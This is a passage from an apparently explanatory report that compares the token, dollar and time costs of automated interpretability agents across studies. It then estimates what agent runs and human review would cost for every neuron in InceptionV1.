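| Khan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, per component | 230,000 | $0.91 | No figure |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-5.4, per component | 117,000 | $0.48 | No figure |
| Khan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, per component | 83,000 | $0.21 | No figure |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, GPT-4o mini, per feature | 17,000 | $0.006 | 176 seconds |

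A one-shot label from GPT-4o mini took 727 tokens, seven seconds and $0.0002, so testing multiplied the cost by about 30. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that a frontier model would cost no more than 13 cents per feature. For GPT-4o mini, the same method gives less than a third of the measured cost, so 40 cents may be more realistic. That would be in the same range as the costs Khan and colleagues report.

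None of the three studies measures how long a person needs to review an investigation. This figure matters most for the labour argument because review could cost far more than running the agent. At these prices, 10,000 investigations, one for each neuron in InceptionV1, would cost between about $60 and $9,000. Reviewing each record for five minutes, the time allowed earlier for a quick look at a neuron without an agent, would take 833 hours. That comes to about $104,000 at $125 an hour, the rate behind the old guess of $250,000 per person-year. The reviewer would get much more evidence than from a quick look, but would save time only if the agent's record could be trusted without reading it.

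This calculation is also hypothetical because no published study appears to have used an agent to investigate every neuron of InceptionV1, or of any other complete vision model. MAIA and its successor OpenMAIA, which uses open-source models, can examine vision neurons one at a time. The prices above come from work on language models, where a test input is a sentence. An agent for InceptionV1 would have to generate and edit images, and explaining the connections between the network's neurons would take additional work.
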